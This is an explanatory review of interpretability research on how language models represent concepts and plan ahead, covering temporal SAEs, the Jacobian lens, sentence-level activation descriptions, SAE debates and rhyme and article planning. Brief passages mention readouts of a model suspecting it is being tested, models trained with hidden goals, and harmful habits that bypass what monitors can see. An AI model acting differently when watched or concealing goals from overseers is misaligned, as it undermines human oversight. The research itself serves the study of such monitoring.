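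On Gemma 2 2B, the high-level features changed less abruptly between tokens than those of a comparable SAE without this term (0.10 against 0.15 on the paper's measure, where lower is smoother). Both SAEs explained 75% of the variance, so the added smoothness did little to worsen reconstruction. Probes trained on the new features were also better at identifying the subject of an exam question and at telling which question a token came from. When the researchers compared each token with a random earlier one instead of the one just before it, accuracy at telling which question a token came from rose by 11 points in the small model Pythia-160M, but accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10 points.

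They also joined unrelated texts, including a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin and an encyclopedia article about *Animal Farm*. Different features became active for different texts, and some stayed active after their own text had ended. The encoder reads one position at a time, so this persistence must come from the model's activations, not from the tool. But the training objective selects for features that persist, so the result is little evidence of how common such features are.

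Temporal Feature Analysis, a method from Lubana and colleagues, splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new. It builds the predictable part using attention over earlier activations. The new part is at right angles to the predictable one, and only the new part has to be sparse. The predictable part tracked events in stories and changed smoothly over conversations between a user and an assistant. It also handled garden path sentences, such as "The old man the boats", where the reader has to revise their first interpretation. Standard SAEs did worse on all of these.

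Most of the lasting features in these studies are topics, genres and events rather than plans or beliefs. Both methods also look for things that stay the same or follow from what came before, so they may miss a plan that a model stores at one position and looks up five words later.

### The Jacobian lens

A lens avoids the labelling problem by translating an activation into words from the model's vocabulary. The simplest version, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the steps that normally follow the last layer, including W_U, the matrix that produces the token scores. This works fairly well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones, because the model doesn't yet represent concepts in the same directions as at the output.

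*Verbalizable Representations*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose a researcher changes the activation at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount, δ. The final residual stream at some position t′, either the same one or a later one, then changes by approximately:

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Each of its entries states how much one entry of the final vector changes per unit of change in one entry of the earlier vector. The Jacobian is different for every text, so the researchers averaged it over source positions, over all the positions that follow and over 1,000 prompts:

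J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

The averaging matters most. A direction that leads to the word "sight" only through some peculiarity of one poem will mostly disappear from the average. A direction that makes the model more likely to write "sight", now or later, in many different texts will survive. The lens then applies the usual output steps to the translated activation:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

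The result is a score for every token, and researchers read the highest-scoring words. Suppose a toy model uses vectors with two entries, and in the final vector the first entry corresponds to "hid" and the second to "gave". Suppose also that the later layers swap the two entries on average. The logit lens reads an activation of (4, 2) as "hid". The J-lens first applies the average swap, which gives (2, 4), and then reads the activation as "gave", the word it promotes.

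*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26 of 34. In the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word from layer 22 to 24.

An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix to each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, explains this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. He writes that a trained predictor learns what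 usually accompanies a concept by the last layer, including anything the model later works out from it, whereas the Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger those later computations.

### Testing the lens

Each word's score comes from a direction in activation space, its J-lens vector, so researchers can intervene with the lens as well as read from it. To swap "spider" for "ant", they put the two vectors side by side in a matrix V and calculate how much of each the activation contains, c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. They exchange the two amounts to get σ(c) and write them back:

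h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Changing the activation only along these two directions changes Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The researchers repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. The swap made the matching new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model still had to compute the answer from the new animal. If the "ant" vector already contained some of "6" and the swap simply inserted the answer, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

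They also tested how much of a concept's representation the lens captures. They recorded activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into two parts, the best-fitting combination of 16 J-lens vectors and the remainder. The first part belongs to what the paper calls the J-space, the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors can build. This part typically contained only 6–7% of the variance.

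This small part had most of the effect on what the model reported. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, swapping the J-space parts of two concepts moved the new sport into the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders at the same strength did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. This partly follows from the method, which selects directions for their effect on future words. The equivalent result for reasoning is more informative because the researchers found the intermediate concepts with contrast vectors rather than the lens. Swapping the J-space parts of these vectors redirected the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainders. Blocking re-entry reduced the rate for the remainders to 6%.

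One swap can also change several kinds of answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital in the model's answers to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. In the full results, however, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 types of question, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

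The readout also lasts across positions, which matters for higher-level features. In the middle layers, the top word at one position tends to remain the top word at nearby positions. The readout has little meaningful content in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers it switches to the next token. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a list of animals followed by a list of colours. Animal words filled the readout during the first list, including animals the model hadn't reached yet, but a single colour displaced most of them. When the words on a list were unrelated, the readout held only about six of those already read at any one time.

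The same paper applies the lens to planned rhymes, choices of strategy, suspicions of being tested and the Assistant character. These readouts are harder to check than those in the example about a spider's legs because there is no single right answer to compare them with.

### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only show concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, which a reader has to put together. Nanda and two of his students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, applied the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. On ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of verse that could be prose, they often saw tokens meaning "what does this mean". Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or keep up a rhyme. They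 consider the result preliminary, and used only two prompts for each type of text. They suspect that English-language models represent something similar that the lens cannot show.

The readout is also an unordered list. "Tom", "guard", "keys" and "knows" might mean that the guard knows about the keys, or that Tom knows about the guard. *Verbalizable Representations* acknowledges that the model may bind concepts together in ways the lens doesn't show, and researchers need those bindings to tell who believes what.

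Some processing bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When it had to continue the passage, however, it carried on in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout in every task, but the model depended on it only to name the language and the author. In another experiment, the model broke its lines at the right length without any number appearing in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer.

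Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position also affected some tasks much more than others. Even when the researchers did this over a wide range of layers, the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero, and its sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

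An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent. The researchers call processing that bypasses the J-space "automatic", but they can't yet predict which tasks fall into this group. Staying in character could be one of them, since a chat model has had a lot of practice at it. The researchers point out that a harmful habit could also become automatic if training reinforced it often enough.

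### What outside reviewers found

Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate steps in a form that many later computations can use, and that the J-lens gives partial access to those steps. His team reproduced the lens with only 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that ten prompts would work almost as well as 1,000.

Their results on Qwen were mixed. The lens recovered intermediate concepts when the model worked between languages or read misspelled words, and swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks experimental error or a less capable model could explain this. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects the questions were too easy. For a pair such as France and Paris, the model may combine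 a general "Frenchness" with "capital city", without first working out the country. Anthropic's comparison of depths was meant to rule out this kind of shortcut, but so far it has clearly succeeded only on Anthropic's models.

Nanda also expects many false positives, and more trouble with interventions than with reading. Each J-lens vector is a noisy estimate, so removing it deletes only part of the concept, and pushing harder to make up for this also amplifies the noise. When the model writes a long text, steering against the word "test" also makes it less likely to write "test", and the rest of the text may change simply because that word is missing.

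Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists behind the brain theory that inspired the paper's title, question the paper's estimate that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time. They think the content is closer to a single state of mind with several facets, because many of the words are redundant. So "ocean", "whale" and "swimming" in a list shouldn't count as three separate findings.

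### Descriptions in sentences

Some newer tools describe an activation in whole sentences, which can express relations that a list of words cannot. *Verbalizable Representations* distinguishes three kinds. In the simplest, researchers insert the activation into a prompt and have the same model continue the text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions such as "Is this character lying?" about an activation. A natural language autoencoder works like an SAE, except that the code in the middle is text. One network writes a description of the activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

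All of these can produce made-up descriptions. An oracle is itself a language model, and its answer that Tom is lying may be based only on his words, since people in stories who deny having the keys are usually lying. Matched pairs of scenes, like those used for contrast vectors, help catch this, because an oracle that calls Tom a liar in both scenes is guessing from his words. Researchers can also train a model to have a known hidden goal and check whether the description includes it, or steer the model and check whether the description changes accordingly.

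A natural language autoencoder has a built-in check, because a description that leaves out something important should produce a poor reconstruction of the activation. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every sentence in the description is true. The second network, which rebuilds the activation from the description, might ignore a false detail or rely on a quirk of wording that a human reader wouldn't notice. A stricter test is to delete or reverse a single claim, such as "Tom is hiding the keys", and rebuild the activation again. If the reconstruction is just as good, it provides no evidence for the claim.

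In Anthropic's tests, the J-lens and natural language autoencoders tended to agree on when a model suspected it was being tested. Nanda thinks this agreement partly corroborates both tools, but notes that both depend on the structure of the model's vocabulary, so they could make the same mistakes. He isn't confident enough in the descriptions to treat them as the right answers when judging other tools.

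### Whether dictionaries are worth the trouble

In 2025, two sets of results led many researchers to doubt that SAEs are very useful in practice. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of methods for detecting concepts in a model's activations and for steering its output. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any intervention on its activations, and contrast vectors detected concepts better than SAEs did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), which reported that an ordinary linear probe for harmful requests generalised better to new kinds of request than a probe restricted to a few SAE features. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority.

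*SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) responds to *AxBench* by arguing that steering depends on which features researchers choose. It separates features that respond to a concept in the input from features that promote it in the output. A feature can do the first without the second. After the researchers removed features with little effect on the output, steering improved by a factor of two to three and became competitive with methods that use labelled examples. This is a good partial answer, but it also means that a feature's label, which usually comes from the text that activates it, is a poor guide to the feature's effect on the output.

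Defenders of SAEs respond to the DeepMind results by arguing that detecting a known harm is the wrong job for an SAE. Bhalla and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whether dictionaries have any advantage over probes when researchers already know what to look for, but recommend dictionaries for finding the unexpected. They applied their temporal SAE to pairs of chatbot replies in which human raters had marked the less harmful reply. Features for violence and crime were more active in the rejected replies, as expected, but so were features for legal language and quotations, because of a difference in length. The raters often had to choose between a short, irrelevant reply and a long, harmful one, so a model trained on their choices could learn to prefer short replies. Researchers would not have known to train a probe for this. Nanda, whose team published the negative results, still considers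 SAEs useful but limited. He expects them to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens does, along with many more unimportant ones.

A third criticism, made by Ronge and colleagues in January 2026, is that steering with dictionary features is fragile. Bhalla and colleagues found the same with standard SAEs, which needed precise tuning and, at high strengths, often made the model repeat a single word. Their own high-level features worked over a wider range of strengths. In a test with 30 features, these combined coherence and successful steering better than the standard SAEs did, including the best public one for the same model. They attribute the difference to training. Steering usually keeps a feature active over a whole text, which is normal for a feature that lasts but very unusual for one that marks the first word of a sentence. If they are right, some of the fragility comes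 from steering with features that aren't high-level.

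## Planning a rhyme

Rhyme is the most closely studied case of planning in language models. A rhyming line has to end in one of a small set of words, and researchers know in advance roughly where that word will come.

Planning has two parts. In forward planning, the model represents the rhyme word, or some property of it, before it reaches the end of the line. In backward planning, that representation influences the words in between, so they lead up to the rhyme. In the couplet about Tom, a representation of "sight" at the start of his line would be forward planning. If that representation also makes the model write that Tom slips the keys "out of" something, rather than into his pocket, the model has planned backward too.

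Researchers disagree about what counts as planning. For Maar and colleagues, forward planning needs only a representation at an earlier position that encodes properties of a later word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires the representation to cause a specific word or concept to appear more than one token later, and also to cause the model to write a context that suits that word or concept. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict its next several numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them. In another of their examples, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and deleting this representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" next either way, so it isn't planning backward from "Austin" to the words that lead up to it.

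### Rabbits and habits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then traced the word "rabbit" back through an attribution graph, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. In this type of transcoder, each feature can contribute to the output of the MLP in its own layer and to those of later MLPs.

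The researchers had expected improvisation, but an important part of the graph ran through the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. Features at "it" activated features for rhyming with that sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline. These candidate-word features then contributed to features at the last position that promote writing "rabbit".

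Since the graph describes a copy of the model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its account on the real model. At each token of the prompt, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, added a "green" feature from another poem, and measured the probability of a different final word. The intervention had an effect only at the newline. This is hard to explain if the "green" feature simply makes the model more likely to write "green", because such a feature should work best immediately before the last word.

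The planned word also influenced the words before it. In an attribution graph for "like", the "rabbit" features at the newline promoted features active before comparisons such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. When the model generated the whole line 500 times under each intervention, the line's structure changed to suit the new ending. This is evidence at the grade of organisation.

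In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting either "rabbit" or "green" led the model to end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which reads naturally but no longer rhymes. Other lines were more forced, such as one about a bot that "tried to be helpful and green". One line from the "rabbit" injection ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

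Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. They tested different positions in only one poem. They also describe their case studies as a biased sample of successes, since the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their results show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

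*Verbalizable Representations* adds a case from a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt was "The soldier marched into the night", and at the start of the next line the readout contained "fight". The model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the "fight" J-lens vector with the "light" one, the ending changed to "morning light".

Both words rhyme with "night", so the model must have represented a particular word as well as a sound. But the researchers made the swap at every token position, so the result doesn't show where the model stores the plan. The word that changed also comes directly before the rhyme, so this example involves planning less far ahead than "like a starving rabbit". The result comes from only one couplet, and Nanda's team had no success with the lens on poetry in Qwen.

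### Changing the rhyme in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat these experiments on Claude, so they have looked for the same behaviour in models whose weights are public. Maar and colleagues tested 23 of these, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3. They applied their rhyme vectors at a single token near the end of the first line to steer each model from one rhyme to another, using 20 pairs of rhymes such as "-ing" and "-ight".

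In nearly every model, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines ended in the correct one. The exceptions, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, were among the worst at rhyming. In one couplet, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering towards "-ight" changed the second line's ending to "bathed in a golden light".

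Hanna and Ameisen obtained a weaker version of the same result with transcoder features. They studied five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 985 opening lines written by a larger Qwen model so that the models couldn't recite memorised couplets. Without steering, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. They then multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 at the end of the first line and added the features for another rhyme at seven times their usual activation. With this steering, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% counting pairs that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". The rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so the steering probably left some of the original rhyme's features unchanged.

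Both groups call this forward planning, but some of the results could have a much simpler explanation. In the first few layers, the activation at the last word mostly identifies that word, so changing it is close to editing the poem. The later layers then process the first line as if it ended in a different word, and any model that can rhyme will rhyme with that word instead. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word typically worked in the lower layers, which is what this explanation predicts.

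An effect at the newline is more informative. A newline has no sound of its own, so if changing its activation changes the rhyme, the model must have put information about the rhyme there and used it later.

### Last word or newline

Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line, which came on average eight tokens after the newline. On ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did about as well as a guess based on word frequencies. On couplets, probes at the newline did far better. In the largest model of each family, they also clearly outperformed probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

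Ma and Rui then patched activations between pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt began with "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and its partner ended the same line with "fear". They replaced the activation at the line's last word or at the newline with the one from the partner prompt, and counted how often the second line rhymed with the partner's word. The table gives the results for four models when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers at once.

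| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The newline contains information about the coming rhyme in the three largest models, but only Gemma-3-27B uses it. When Ma and Rui patched that model one layer at a time, the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers and lost most of its influence around layer 30 of 62. The newline began to control the rhyme at the same depth, a shift they call a handoff, and patching it at layer 33 produced the new rhyme in 63% of lines.

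Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer that each copy information between positions. When the researchers replaced only what these heads copied from the last word to the newline, the model produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the newline's whole activation. Replacing five random heads had no effect.

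The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, so Ma and Rui checked the results with contrast vectors for ten rhymes. Steering at the newline produced the new rhyme in 85–95% of lines in Gemma-3-27B between layers 30 and 40, and almost never in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The difference between the models is therefore much more certain than the exact figure of 63%.

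Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma 3 27B and the older Gemma 2 9B. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Gemma 3 12B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B don't use the newline. Ma and Rui don't establish what makes Gemma 3 27B different.

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) initially reported replicating Claude's planning position in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As in Claude, his intervention worked at a single position. But in July 2026 he added a correction saying that this position was the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme word, not the newline.

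In a follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin tested four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In six of the seven, the intervention worked only at the last token, and in the seventh only at the token before it. Random features also had their greatest effect at the last token, though that effect was much smaller. An intervention that works at only one position is therefore weak evidence of planning unless that position is well before the rhyme.

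When Jacopin injected a word at the newline and let the model write the whole line, the word came first in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. He had found his features by looking for ones that promote particular words, so he could have missed features that represent a plan. He therefore also replaced the newline's entire activation, at every layer, with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. These small models evidently don't use the newline to plan a rhyme.

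### Whether the line prepares the rhyme

These results all concern the last word of the line. Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test to find out whether the earlier words lead up to it. They removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. The prompt is then a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that it belongs to a poem. If the model still tends to complete it with "trick", or another word ending in "-ick", the line itself must favour that rhyme.

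All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which Maar and colleagues defined as the average frequency of the other rhymes. When they steered a model towards a new rhyme, the lines it wrote favoured that rhyme almost as strongly as ordinary lines favoured theirs. They conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

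Hanna and Ameisen came to nearly the opposite conclusion about Qwen-3. They took a line the model had written without steering and one it had written while steered towards a new rhyme, and deleted the last word of each. Then they had the model finish both lines while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had set up the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original line, but it was equally likely to do so after either. Without steering, the model ended the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those lines can't have committed it very strongly to the new one.

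Steering changed the words in the middle of the line, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. In the larger models, the results moved slightly in the direction expected from backward planning.

### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is that the two tests set different standards. The regeneration test removes the first line and the steering, so even a slight preference in the remaining words can show up. Hanna and Ameisen keep both in place, so their test detects preparation only if it still makes a difference when the model already has information about which rhyme to produce.

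Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model might write a word ending in "-ick" 15% of the time, when chance would be 3%. The regeneration test would count this as backward planning. If we then restore the first line and steer the model towards "-ain", it can easily write "enduring every pain", and might do so just as often as it reaches an "-ain" word in a line it wrote for that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's test would then find no backward planning, because the line made "-ick" more likely without making "-ain" difficult. Other lines restrict the ending more. "Slipped them out of" leads so strongly to "sight" that a model would struggle to end the line with anything else. A model that often writes lines like this should pass both tests.

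The interventions also differ. For each model, Maar and colleagues chose the layer and position where their vector worked best, and that position could be the last word of the first line. Their vector contains everything that lines ending in "-ight" have in common, which could include meaning as well as sound, since "night", "light" and "bright" have related meanings. It might make the model write about light, and a line about light is more likely to end in "light" even if the model didn't plan the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen changed only features for individual vowels and consonants at the end of the first line. This avoids most of the problem with meaning, but misses any plan that their features don't capture.

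The choice of models also matters. Hanna and Ameisen studied only Qwen3, and Ma and Rui found no sign that any Qwen3 model uses the newline. Testing Gemma 3 27B with the steering kept in place would be a fairer comparison with Claude.

The two groups agree more closely on how the models produce the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets from each model. In one couplet, Qwen-3 14B follows "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model shows little sign of planning when it begins the second line. About halfway through, features that represent nearing the end of a line become active. These features direct attention to the end of the first line, which brings features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line. The sound features then stay active until the model writes the rhyme.

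Maar and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Gemma 2 9B, where two attention heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline. They do this at every token of the second line, but strongly affect the model's choice of words only at some tokens, usually towards the end. The researchers tested the two heads on four couplets by giving them the outputs they would have had under steering, while leaving the rest of the model unsteered. In the couplet about "every trick", steering towards "-ain" changed the model's preferred ending to "sun and rain". The logit difference between this ending and the original one was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with it, and 4.61 when the researchers changed only the two heads. The heads therefore recovered 7.21 of the 8.08-point increase, or 89%. Across the four couplets, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%.

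So in both models, the rhyme mainly influences the last few words. This can still involve some preparation, since "sun and rain" is three words long. Hanna and Ameisen also found that in a minority of couplets, Qwen-3 14B represented the specific word it was about to rhyme with, such as "night" before "in the night". When they activated features of this kind while the models continued simple children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a phrase that fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream", but the results depended heavily on how strongly they steered.

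Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is rare because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the goal and also prepare for it, in a way that differs for every kind of text. Pre-training may not reward this much, because the model always receives the correct preceding words, even where it would have written worse ones. They expect more pressure to plan when a model trains on its own output, because it then has to continue from its own badly prepared lines. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on their planning measures, which fits this idea but doesn't isolate the cause.

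### Which claims survive

In every study of models that rhyme reliably, information at the end of the first line controls a rhyme several words later, and researchers can change the rhyme by changing activations there. The words before the rhyme often change too, but whether they prepare for the new rhyme depends on the model and the test.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B use a planned rhyme stored at the newline, but most of the other models tested don't, even when a probe can read the rhyme from that position.

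The strongest claim is that a model picks a specific word in advance and builds a whole line towards it. The evidence comes almost entirely from Claude. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku are persuasive because the planned word changed the grammar of the line as well as its ending, but they cover only a few dozen poems and use tools that only Anthropic has. Haiku may plan better than the open models, or Anthropic's larger transcoder may reveal plans that other tools don't. The patching results make the second explanation less likely for the newline in Qwen3 and Llama-3, since replacing a whole activation would also replace any hidden plan stored in it.

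### Whether looking back counts as planning

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme depends on the last word of the first line the whole time the model is writing the second. These models seem to retrieve information from that word when they produce the rhyme. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) found an attention head in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that could do this. It promotes information about sounds when the model has to rhyme.

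Under Maar and colleagues' definition, this could count as forward planning. "Night" and "light" share an ending, so any representation of how "night" sounds also encodes a property of "light". But almost every model that can rhyme would then satisfy the definition, including one that chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the last word of the line.

Looking back shouldn't by itself disqualify a model, though, because Claude 3.5 Haiku does it too. Its features for "rabbit" are active only at the newline, so it has to retrieve the plan from there through attention when it writes the later words. The difference is in what the model retrieves. Haiku retrieves a word that it hasn't written yet, and had "habit" available as an alternative, whereas a model that looks back at "night" retrieves a word already in the poem, along with a constraint that dozens of other words would satisfy.

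A rhyme sound can still guide a line when the model hasn't chosen the final word. If a model looked back at the "-ight" sound at every word and always chose words that kept a good rhyme possible, its couplets would be as well prepared as those of a model with a fixed target word. But the open models seem to use the rhyme sound mostly near the end of the line, so looking back at it explains how they rhyme without showing that they planned the line around it.

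The distinction also affects what someone monitoring the model could learn. In Haiku, they can tell from a reading at the newline that "rabbit" is coming, before the model writes "His hunger". In a model that only looks back, they can tell from the last word of the first line which sound the next line should end in, but a reader of the poem would already know that.

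## Planning other outputs: grammar, code, whole answers and game moves

A good rhyming couplet is hard to interpret because a model can write one without planning it. English grammar offers a smaller test that is harder to pass without planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", expecting the answer "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Without a plan, it could write "a", the more common article, and then find a noun to match, such as "bookkeeper". A model that reliably writes "an" in these cases must already have some information about the noun.

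### Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

The test set described 458 professions and objects, 105 of which needed "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen scored the two articles separately. All the models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never wrote "an". The share of "an" cases that a model got right rose steadily through the middle sizes and first exceeded 80% at 14 billion parameters.

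In the attribution graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting are already active at "is". They activate features that promote "accountant", which activate features that promote "an".

Hanna and Ameisen tested this account by selecting the features at "is" that promoted the expected noun or often responded to it. Setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an" on prompts that a model had got right. Multiplying them by five raised it sharply on prompts that a model had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect where the right article was "a", which makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs the noun only to override it. The mid-sized models seem to have the necessary connections but don't always activate the features. When they failed on "an", they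 had far fewer noun features active than when they succeeded.

The noun features influence the choice of article mostly through other features. Hanna and Ameisen tested this because the effect could have been direct. The direction for "accountant" might point partly towards "an" in the model's output, in which case amplifying it would raise the score for "an" even if the model never computed which article the noun needs. When they amplified the noun features again while holding all the other features at their original values, the effect was much weaker, and the amplification did harm about as often as it helped.

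They also amplified noun features while the models continued children's stories. The noun often appeared, but rarely with "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence against a direct link between the noun features and the article, and suggests that the models prepare for the noun only where the prompt already calls for a phrase like "an accountant".

Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, and begins it as it would any word made of several tokens. That explanation is less plausible for verbs. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete passages like "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", where the verb depends on the number after it. Models with at least 8 billion parameters wrote "is" every time the answer was 1, while smaller ones mostly wrote "are". The smaller models could do the subtraction, because they still gave the right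 number when the researchers supplied the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". In the larger models, a wrong verb often changed the number. After a wrong "is", they tended to write "1" even if more animals were left, so the planned number can still change.

A model could also choose the verb by working out only that the answer is singular, without representing the number 1. Maar and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B with questions about lost keys. They steered the model at the question mark, from an answer of 3 towards an answer of 1. This produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%, although the figures for one question were 93% and 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have affected the number as well as the verb. Steering the other way changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3. This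 result fits a separate representation of singular and plural at least as well as a planned number.

Maar and colleagues also tested the choice of article ("a" or "an") in all 23 of their models. They wrote questions that suggest a noun without naming it, for pairs such as "eye" and "heart". They computed a contrast vector for each pair and added it at one token near the end of the question. In every model, the answers shifted towards the new noun and the articles shifted to match. Steering worked well on neutral questions that either noun could answer. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than that noun's own questions did, probably because the model stores the answer at several positions and layers.

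The vector may have changed how the model interpreted the question, as with the last word of a couplet. That matters less here, because the model still had to use information about "heart" to write "a" before it. A bigger weakness is that the researchers counted "a" and "an" anywhere in the answer, and some of these will have belonged to other nouns.

Some of the 23 models have only 1 billion parameters, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never wrote "an". The two results are compatible because Maar and colleagues looked for a shift in how often each article appears, and a model can show that shift while still making many mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen also found noun features in the models that failed.

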